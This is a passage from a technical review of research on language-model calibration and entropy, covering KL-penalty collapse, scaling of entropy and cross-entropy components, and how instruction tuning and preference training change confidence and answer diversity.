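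Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty prevents collapse, partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for log-probability under the starting model. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every response a probability above zero. This is correct if collapse means that some probabilities reach exactly zero, but they can still be as small as e^−100. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same formula. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward can concentrate nearly all the probability in one place, and when rewards are equal, any imbalance in the base model remains. They argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, even if the training algorithm works perfectly.

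Dymetman adds a reason why a real model may not reach π*. A language model can easily put all the probability on one correct response, because it only has to make one token very likely at each position. Spreading the probability over all the correct responses in the right proportions is much harder, because the choices at different positions have to fit together. When the penalty is weak, the most accurate solution the model can reach scores best on the objective, and that solution may be very narrow.

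This happens in a small example with three possible tokens and texts three tokens long. A text counts as correct if its first and last tokens are the same, so nine of the 27 possible texts are correct. In the trained model, the last token can depend on the second token but not on the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three texts that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single text. With still weaker penalties, the entropy fell to about 0.04 nats, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. The model could also represent distributions much closer to the filtered model, but their accuracy was far lower, only 39% in one case.

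Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The handicap does not fully explain the collapse, since gradient training with a weak penalty collapsed even when the model could represent the filtered model exactly.

Making the KL penalty stronger can reduce accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that plan a route by choosing one node after another. Without the penalty, the diversity of their routes keeps declining during training. The penalty preserves some of that diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. The loss of accuracy is greatest when the base model gives a valid next step a very low probability, because the penalty limits how far training can raise it.

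## Measurements across model sizes

The argument that base models are calibrated applies to small and large models alike, at least for short answers. If the argument is right, a larger model should give sharper distributions because it predicts text better. Most measurements find that larger models rank the options better and have lower entropy. To judge whether the extra sharpness is justified, researchers can compare the fall in entropy with the fall in loss.

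### How much sharpening a better model has earned

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on real text (also called cross-entropy). The entropy is the log loss the model would have if real text followed its probabilities exactly. They derive this definition from calibration of the top probability by replacing the right-or-wrong score with the log loss and averaging over all inputs instead of grouping them by confidence.

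Suppose a small model answers two-option questions. It gives its top option a probability of 0.6 every time and is right on 60% of the questions, so its entropy and loss are both 0.67 nats. A larger model gives its top option 0.9 and is right on 90%, so its entropy and loss are both 0.33. Its predictions are much sharper, and its higher accuracy justifies this. A third model also gives its top option 0.9 but is right on only 60% of the questions. Its entropy is also 0.33, but its loss is 0.98, which is worse than the small model's.

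If models stay calibrated as they grow, their entropy must fall along with their loss. This is a weak test of calibration, because a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others can still pass it.

### Splitting the loss into ranking and probabilities

A model's cross-entropy can fall because it ranks the correct token higher, or because it assigns better probabilities while keeping the same ranking. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss to separate these two effects. At each position in a text, the paper counts how many tokens the model rates above the correct one. This count, e, is 0 when the correct token comes first and 4 when it comes fifth.

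Let p_e be the share of positions with a count of e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the correct token at those positions. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so grouping the positions by e turns the cross-entropy L into

L = −Σ p_e log Q_e.

The values Q_e need not sum to one, because each comes from a different set of positions. If their sum is C, dividing each by C gives a proper distribution, q_e = Q_e / C. Substituting C × q_e for Q_e, then adding and subtracting Σ p_e log p_e, gives

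L = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e / q_e) − log C.

Yan and colleagues call the first term Error-Entropy. It is the entropy of the correct token's rank, so it is low when that rank is nearly always the same. The second term, Self-Alignment, is the KL divergence of p from q. It is zero when the probability at each rank is proportional to how often the correct token has that rank. They call the last quantity (log C) Confidence, and a higher value lowers the loss.

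Error-Entropy depends only on ranks, so temperature cannot change it. The table shows this for a model that gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on every question, with each probability exactly matching how often that option is right.

| Temperature | Error-Entropy | Self-Alignment | Confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.36 |
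| 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.78 |

Here Self-Alignment accounts for all the harm done by sharpening. The Confidence term stays at zero even as the model sharpens, because the model's distribution is the same on every question and sums to one. Confidence rises above zero only when the distribution varies between questions. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.9 on each two-option question it gets right, and barely more than 0.5 on each one it gets wrong. Then C is 1.4 and Confidence is 0.34. With an accuracy of 60%, the loss is 0.34 nats, about half the Error-Entropy of 0.67. Confidence therefore depends more on confidence ranking than on sharpness, since it rises when a model spreads its probability on questions where its top option is wrong.

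### Does only the ranking scale?

Yan and colleagues measured the three terms in 32 pretrained models, including the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen2.5 families. None of the models were instruction-tuned. They have between 1.2 million and 70 billion parameters, excluding the input embedding layer. The test texts were 1,000 passages each from Wikipedia, C4 (a collection of web pages) and GitHub code, about 2.2 million tokens in all.

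They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each term against the logarithm of model size. A good fit means the term follows a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by the same factor. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains, for all the models together.

| Text | Cross-entropy | Error-Entropy | Self-Alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
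| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only Error-Entropy scales. They argue that cross-entropy appears to follow a power law in small models because Error-Entropy makes up 80% to 90% of it there. As models grow, that share shrinks and the other terms make cross-entropy deviate from the power law.

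The results are good evidence that larger models rank the correct token better. Error-Entropy falls fairly steadily over almost five orders of magnitude, and adding a 405-billion-parameter Llama model did not change the pattern. The evidence that cross-entropy itself does not scale is much weaker. Its R² is only 0.02 to 0.05 lower than Error-Entropy's. On C4, cross-entropy fits better within the Pythia family (0.99 against 0.98) and very slightly better within GPT-2. The one large difference in favour of Error-Entropy is for GPT-2 on GitHub, where its R² is 0.93, against 0.07 for cross-entropy.

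The other two terms also follow a power law in some families. Within Qwen2.5, the fit for Self-Alignment has an R² of 0.94 on Wikipedia and 0.95 on GitHub. Within GPT-2, the fit for Confidence has an R² of 0.94 on C4. The poor fits for all models together may therefore come from differences between families, such as their training data. A term can also change with size even when its R² is low. Yan and colleagues report that Self-Alignment tends to rise with size, which would mean that the probabilities of larger models match their own pattern of errors less well.

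The paper's text and table report different R² values for Confidence across all models. The text gives 0.1002, 0.0625 and 0.2116, but the table gives 0.0202, 0.0492 and 0.0203. The numbers in the text may come from a separate table of differences between exponents, which also contains 0.0625. All six values are low, so the conclusion is the same with either set.

A more basic problem is that Error-Entropy measures how predictable the correct token's rank is, not how high it is. A model that always ranked the correct token fifth would have an Error-Entropy of zero, even though its top-ranked token would always be wrong. Real models rank the correct token first far more often than fifth, so a lower value usually means a better ranking. Even so, the share of correct tokens ranked first would be a more direct measure.

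Error-Entropy also can't keep falling towards zero. Human text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would often rank the actual next token second or third. In the four-option example, the model at temperature 1 has the correct probabilities, but its Error-Entropy is still 1.28. This unpredictability could also explain the slowdown in large models more simply, since cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the text.

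Yan and colleagues suggest penalising the Confidence term during training, because it isn't directly related to ranking. They derive the gradient of this loss but report no training run with it. The two-option example is a reason for caution. The Confidence term was high there because the model was less sure where it was wrong, which is useful behaviour that the penalty would discourage.

The three terms also improve at different times during training. In Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, Error-Entropy fell first, and the other two terms improved mainly after most of that drop. A model seems to learn most of its ranking before it learns to assign suitable probabilities to the ranks.

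### Entropy in long generated texts

Cao and colleagues tested directly whether entropy tracks loss. They used 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from a writing forum, and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. It was given 128 tokens of the human text, plus the story prompt or the problem, and generated up to 1,024 tokens. At each step, they compared the model's average entropy on its own text with its average loss at the same position in the human text.

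The loss stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on. The entropy began close to the loss and then climbed, and the gap between them kept growing. Base models' predicted distributions are therefore too flat on long texts.

This doesn't contradict the calibration argument for short answers, because the loss is measured after human writing and the entropy after the model's own. A model can predict well after every human passage and still drift once it has written something odd, because its next predictions depend on that text. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that bounds this drift. If the model's divergence from real text is ε, its entropy at step t differs from its loss by at most ε + √(εt). For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.11 nats at the first step and about 3.2 nats at the thousandth.

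In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, excerpts with an entropy below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as an encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. Those near 2.5 nats were mostly readable, and those at about 5 nats or more were incoherent.

The gap between entropy and loss follows a power law in model size. For the two kinds of prose, the exponent is about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only 11% smaller. For code, the exponent is about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the gap.

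Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which rare tokens cause the drift. The model trains on m tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary where the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing from the tokens it has seen. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails" and draws from a higher-entropy distribution from then on. If the chance of derailing at each step is s, the chance of having derailed by step t is about s × t while s × t is small, so average entropy rises about linearly with a slope proportional to s.

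The chance s equals the number of tokens seen exactly once, divided by m. Most of these tokens have a true probability near 1/m, because much commoner ones appear several times and much rarer ones usually don't appear. About m^(1/α) tokens have a probability of at least 1/m, so the number seen once grows at the same rate. Dividing by m gives

s ∝ m^(1/α − 1) = m^−(1 − 1/α).

A thousand times more data cuts the chance of derailing to a tenth when α is 1.5, but more data hardly helps when α is close to 1, because it keeps bringing in new rare tokens. The table compares the predicted and fitted exponents for older model families (Llama 2 and Pythia) and newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5).

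| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The account correctly predicts that code improves faster than prose, but three kinds of text are too few to confirm a formula, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is possible only if α is above 1, so it does not cover the prediction for Wikipedia. The formula concerns the amount of training data, while the measurements compare numbers of parameters, so Cao and colleagues assume that developers increase both in proportion. They speculate that the newer families improve faster because of a late training stage on cleaner and less varied data, but most developers have not published the details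 needed to check this.

### Two ways to lower the entropy, and what they cost

If even large base models drift, something other than size must explain why chat models write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues compared base models at temperatures from 0.8 to 1 with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They left out Pythia, which has no instruction-tuned version. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy of the generated text but raised the loss on human text. The temperature that closed the gap between the two was similar at every size, as expected if the models drift to a similar degree.

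Instruction tuning had the same two effects in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. In the largest models it lowered the entropy too much, to below the loss, although the relation between size and the strength of the effect varied across model families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured, so this exception may not be a real property of the models.

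The higher loss means that the instruction-tuned models give less probability to what people wrote. Cao and colleagues treat this as a loss of diversity, but part of the increase may arise because a chat model is no longer meant to continue Wikipedia articles in their original style.

They also prove that lower entropy need not come at this price. A single temperature for whole texts can calibrate the entropy without raising the loss, but it is impractical to compute. Their approximation adjusts each candidate token in two ways. It sharpens the distribution as a temperature would, and it also penalises tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy continuations:

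log p_new(y) = (1 + a) log p(y) − a H(y) + constant,

where H(y) is the expected entropy of the rest of the text after token y, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. A rare token that would derail the text thus loses probability, while an equally rare but harmless one keeps more of it. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict H(y) accurately. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary, so it is not practical in this form.

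### Entropy on right and wrong answers

Average entropy doesn't show whether a model has lower entropy on the questions it answers correctly. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, using Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They measured the entropy of the token distribution at the answer and plotted it separately for right and wrong answers.

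In the Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the entropy distributions for right and wrong answers largely overlap. In those with 32 and 72 billion, the right answers cluster near zero entropy and the wrong ones are more spread out. As the models get larger, entropy therefore falls more on the questions they get right than on those they get wrong, which improves confidence ranking.

Measured by AUROC, with low entropy counting as high confidence, the improvement is moderate, from 0.70 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.77 in the 72-billion-parameter one. AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.69 in law and from 0.63 to 0.73 in mathematics, but in psychology it is 0.77 for both models. Chat models show a similar rise in AUROC as their accuracy improves. Size matters less across families, since a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scores only 0.52, well below the smallest Qwen model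 in the comparison.

Sychev and colleagues nevertheless describe the 1.5-billion-parameter model as better calibrated than the 72-billion-parameter one. Other evidence suggests that the calibration of base models is unrelated to their capability, but this comparison is hard to interpret because its confidence measure, one minus a normalised entropy, is not a probability of being right. If the normalising constant is log 10, for example, a model split evenly between two of ten options gets a confidence of 0.70, although its top probability is only 0.50. A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could therefore look overconfident by this measure.

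Sychev and colleagues also don't specify whether the Qwen models are base or instruction-tuned, and they call the Mistral model "Instruct" in one place and "Base" in another. The separation of entropies might therefore reflect pretraining, later training or both.

### Does low entropy predict accuracy, apart from size?

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes entropy as one of several measures for comparing models without a benchmark. The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion, and one Mistral model with 7 billion. They gave each model the openings of 100 texts from a set of instructions and answers, and measured the entropy of the next token. They averaged this entropy over the texts at each opening length from 20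 to 150 tokens and called the lowest average the model's "entropy floor".

The entropy floor falls as models get larger, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters is −0.85. Models with a lower floor also tend to be more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (rank correlation −0.80).

However, larger models tend to have both lower entropy and higher accuracy, so size alone could produce this correlation. When Chakraborty and colleagues control for size, the correlation shrinks to −0.29 (p = 0.48). If entropy and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about half the time. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but they provide no good evidence that, among models of the same size, those with lower entropy are more accurate.

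The entropy floor also depends on how one measures it. The researchers excluded openings of 10 tokens because several Qwen models had almost no entropy there. On their own test of ambiguous sentences, the correlation between the floor and accuracy was −0.79 with the main set of opening lengths and −0.44, −0.60 and −0.87 with three other sets. They warn that confidence is not the same as calibration and recommend reading the floor together with measures that use accuracy.

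### A limit set by hidden size

Larger models might also be sharper for a reason unrelated to what they know. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, argue that a small model may be unable to produce very sharp distributions. Just before the softmax, a language model represents the context as a list of D numbers, where D is its hidden size. It multiplies this list by a matrix to get one logit for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary.

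If none of the D numbers exceeds σ_h in absolute value, the length of the list as a vector is at most σ_h√D. The matrix can stretch a vector by at most some factor σ_C. The vector of logits therefore has a length of at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C × σ_h. Under this limit, the sharpest possible distribution has one high logit and all the others equal. The gap between them is

g = ρ √(D × V / (V − 1)),

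which is almost exactly ρ√D for a large vocabulary. Each of the other tokens then has e^(−g) times the probability of the top one. Writing x = (V − 1)e^(−g) for their combined weight, the lowest possible entropy is

log(1 + x) + g × x / (1 + x).

This floor rises roughly in proportion to vocabulary size and falls exponentially with the square root of the hidden size. Smaller models usually have a smaller hidden size but often use the same vocabulary as larger models in the same family, so their floor is higher.

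The mathematics is sound, but the floor is probably far too low to matter. With a hidden size of 2,048, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ρ = 1, the floor is about 10^−13 nats. It would reach 0.1 nats only if ρ were below about 0.38. Huang and colleagues report no measured value of ρ for a real model. Chakraborty and colleagues found near-zero entropies in several Qwen models at 10 tokens, which also suggests that the floor is not what keeps the average entropy of small models high.

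Huang and colleagues test their idea with label smoothing, which changes the target in the supervised fine-tuning loss. The target normally gives the correct token a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, it gives that token 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. This penalises extreme confidence, so it should help only models that can become overconfident.

Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the same instructions, with and without smoothing. In the 8-billion model, smoothing cut the ECE on MMLU from 0.050 to 0.012 after training on one set of instructions, while accuracy barely changed (65.1% and 64.6%). The benefit was smaller in the 3-billion model and smaller still in the 1-billion one. This matches the prediction that smoothing helps less in models with a smaller hidden size, but the three models differ in much more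 than hidden size, so the experiment can't show that hidden size is the cause.

Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, is a difficult case for the theory. Its hidden size is only 2,304 and its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the theory predicts that it should be among the models least able to become overconfident. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, its accuracy was 53% and its ECE was 0.341, far higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Smoothing reduced its ECE to 0.020, one of the largest improvements in the study.

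Huang and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemma 2's cap on the size of its logits, which they say lowers the entropy floor. By their own formula, however, the cap should raise the floor, because shrinking the logits narrows the gap between the top token and the rest, just as a temperature above 1 does. Gemma2-2B's overconfidence therefore remains unexplained, and hidden size is at best a minor reason why larger models are sharper.

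## Before and after instruction tuning and preference training

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) made it widely known that post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, can worsen calibration. On MMLU, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, but the post-trained version was not. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open models, where they can read the probabilities of both versions.

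An instruction-tuned model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training, reinforcement learning or both. Comparing it with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of these stages. Separating their effects requires the intermediate versions, which few developers release.

### Calibration of sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from their theorem that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and that models trained on rewards might not be. They tested this with more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The prompts asked for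 a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the responses as the model's confidence.

Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported that larger Pythia models had a lower ECE on MMLU. However, Pythia models of every size scored barely above chance on MMLU, so the benefit of size may be specific to a format these models could hardly handle. On ordinary text, the Pythia models' ECE was below 0.1 at every size.

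Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The maximum possible overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, so a model that is right on 90% of the questions can be overconfident by at most 0.10. Apart from that limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error in these models either.

Of three versions of Mistral 7B (the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO), the DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which covers SFT but not DPO.

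Step-by-step reasoning made calibration worse on the math problems, even in base models, which became underconfident. For example, suppose 30 of 50 responses to a problem end in 42 and the other 20 give many different numbers. The model's confidence in 42 is then 0.60. A single response would be right about 60% of the time, but the most common answer to problems like this is almost always right, so 0.60 is too low a confidence for that answer. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

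The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself is not the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model can predict its own final answers from the question alone. To test this, they trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, in each answer style, to predict the distribution of the model's answers to GSM8K problems. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. This is a correlation on one dataset, but it supports the part of the theory that has no full proof.

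### Exam questions before and after tuning

Instruction tuning changes a model's weights, and people usually run the tuned model with a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the weights from that of the template. The study measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU for six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It tested each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

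| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. The Brier score worsened in all six pairs, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

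Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe both error measures as covering all four options, but the reported values seem to cover only the top option. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.416. Squared error averaged over four options is at most 0.5 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.25 on one it gets right, so at this accuracy the score could not exceed 0.36. If the score covers only the top option, a model with the same accuracy that was always certain would score 0.42. The direction of the change is the same under either reading, but which reading is correct matters when comparing these values with those in other papers.

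Tuning also worsens calibration when a model judges a proposed answer. In one method, researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence. With the plain prompt, average ECE rose from 0.096 in the base models to 0.272 in the tuned ones. The chat template lowered the error in three models and raised it in the other three.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured both entropy and calibration in three pairs of models. They renormalised the probabilities of the answer options and divided the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means the probability is spread evenly across the options. They also asked each model to state a percentage for its chosen answer. The table shows the results on MMLU before and after instruction tuning, with ECE in percentage points.

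| Model | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | ECE, probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.43 → 0.13 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

In the Qwen and Mistral models, entropy fell by half or more after tuning, while accuracy stayed the same. Lowering the temperature of the base model would have had a similar effect. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the ranking is unchanged, because a tuned model could correctly answer some questions it used to miss and miss as many that it used to answer correctly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the base and tuned Qwen models ranked the same option first on at least 1,104 of 1,200 questions.

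Mistral changed more on that dataset. Its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.2%, so it ranked the correct option first more often. Its entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.27, more than the gain in accuracy justified, and its ECE rose from 5.1 to 15.2 points. The same training can therefore improve a model's ranking of the options and worsen its calibration.

ECE based on probabilities rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while ECE based on stated confidence fell in six of them. Some of these improvements may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. After tuning, Llama's stated confidence averaged 90% to 92% on all three datasets. This was close to its 82% accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so its ECE there fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%, a similar average confidence produced an ECE of 23.7 points.

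Proskurina and colleagues also asked whether sharper answers come with more uniform explanations. They sampled five explanations for each question and measured how much the explanations overlapped and what share of their word pairs were distinct. Explanations of the same answer became more alike in all nine combinations, but the share of distinct word pairs rose in some and fell in others.

These changes could have occurred because the tuned model chose a different answer or wrote at a different length. To control for this, the researchers looked at CommonsenseQA questions where both versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal lengths. The overlap still increased in all three models, while the share of distinct word pairs rose by about 0.05 in Mistral and Llama and hardly changed in Qwen. Varied wording is therefore poor evidence that a model is considering different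 answers.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Average calibration error does not show how many wrong answers a model gives with near certainty, and a confidence threshold misses these errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted them in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many about obscure subjects. They classed an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

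Each base model gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, and each tuned model gave between 560 and 2,061, a 10-fold to 35-fold increase within individual pairs. The tuned models also gave a larger number of confident right answers, so these ratios exaggerate how much less reliable a confident answer became. Even so, anyone who relies on the threshold would get a much larger share of wrong answers from the tuned models (10% to 26%) than from the base models (3% to 4%).

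The geometric mean is a weak measure of confidence in a fact because it averages over the whole response. If a ten-token sentence contains a name with probability 0.5 and nine tokens that are certain, its geometric mean is 0.93. If the sentence has nineteen certain tokens instead, the mean is 0.97, which passes the threshold even though the name's probability is still 0.5. If tuned models answer in longer sentences, part of the increase comes from the added length. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models on these questions, which may partly reflect the different prompts.

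Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same bare prompt as their base models, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. In Llama, they rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the tuned model with the template and 108 without it, so about 15% of the increase remained without the template. The share was 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. The weights therefore account for less than half of the increase in two of the three models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they account for most of it.

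The counts also differ between experiments, with the tuned Qwen3 8B making 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in the template experiment. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, although the number of errors increased in every case. The template may matter more here than on MMLU, where the researchers read the letter at a fixed position, because it can change the form of a free response.

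### Entropy and distinct answers at each stage

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares token-level entropy at three stages of one model lineage: Mistral 7B, the same model after SFT, and Zephyr 7B, which adds DPO. The models answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, and Liu measured entropy along each model's most probable response, using only the ten most likely tokens at each position. Leaving out the tail of the distribution understates the entropy, probably most of all in the base model.

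Liu also sampled ten responses per question at temperature 1 and counted how many were distinct. Two responses counted as the same answer if they shared enough letter pairs, with a threshold of 0.4 for the number found in both divided by the number found in either.

| Stage | Token-level entropy (nats) | Distinct answers out of ten | Questions with only one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.175 | 9.28 | 0% |
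| After SFT | 1.055 | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 | 4.0% |

Liu names DPO as the cause of the collapse. The entropies partly support this, since 70% of the total drop came at the DPO stage, but the loss of distinct answers was about the same at both stages. The main evidence that DPO is the cause is therefore in the last column, where the percentages represent three and eight questions out of 200.

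The effect is much larger in some other models. In Qwen3 14B, the average number of distinct answers fell from 9.26 in the base version to 3.58 in the tuned one, and the share of questions for which the model gave only one distinct answer rose from 1% to 28.5%. Qwen has not released the version between SFT and the later stages, so the drop can't be divided between SFT and those stages.

Confidence based on sampling can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all ten samples agree. All such questions get the same confidence, so the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Ten samples are also too few to reliably distinguish a top answer with a probability of 0.95 from one with a probability of 0.99, because all ten agree 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. The tuned Qwen model gave only one distinct answer on 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions.

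Token-level entropy can still vary among questions whose samples all give the same answer. Liu found that its AUROC on these questions was 0.603, which is weak but better than chance. Agreement between samples cannot distinguish among these questions. It could still help separate them from questions where the samples differ, although its AUROC on all 790 questions was only 0.548.

Huang and colleagues report a similar failure on their factual questions. The entropy of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the tuned ones. When they resampled the tuned models on questions with confident errors, the models repeated the same wrong name for 68% of the errors.

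*The Alignment Tax* is a single-author preprint whose accuracy labels came from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. These labels agreed with labels based on the benchmark's reference answers 77% of the time. Counting distinct answers doesn't require accuracy labels, but the counts depend on the rule for grouping responses. When Liu grouped responses by similarity of meaning, the share of questions with only one answer rose from 40% to 79%. In a test on 200 questions, the share was only 6% to 9% under a stricter rule that required two responses to imply each other, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs.

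The results also depend on the length limit. When Liu raised it from 40 to 200 tokens, the share of questions with only one answer fell from 32% to 8%, on a set of 50 questions. Some of the extra variety may be in the wording rather than the answers, since longer responses can be worded in more ways.

The effect also depends on the training recipe. Liu repeated the test on Tulu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, DPO and RLVR. The number of distinct answers fell from 9.46 in the base model to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR, reversing most of the loss. Only one question in 200 ended up with a single answer.

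### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023, finding that SFT generally harmed calibration. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on equal-sized sets of instructions from Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. They measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU. The harm grew with each of the three passes over the data and was greater with Alpaca, whose responses are less varied. After one pass over OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than in the base model, but it got worse in later passes.

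Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and calibration did not get significantly worse. This is a weak test of preference training in general, partly because they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA had also limited the loss of calibration during SFT, where ECE often changed by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next, so the RLHF result may not show what would happen if all the weights were trained. The test is also weak because the starting model had already lost much of its calibration.

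The harm from SFT is consistent with the theory, which allows for it when a model makes several passes over a small set of examples. Wikipedia passages also differ from Alpaca's responses. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a related result for entropy on 40 problems. Averaged over three runs, entropy was 0.227 nats after one pass over the SFT data and 0.120 nats after 5.8 passes. Entropy can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two between models that have both undergone SFT.

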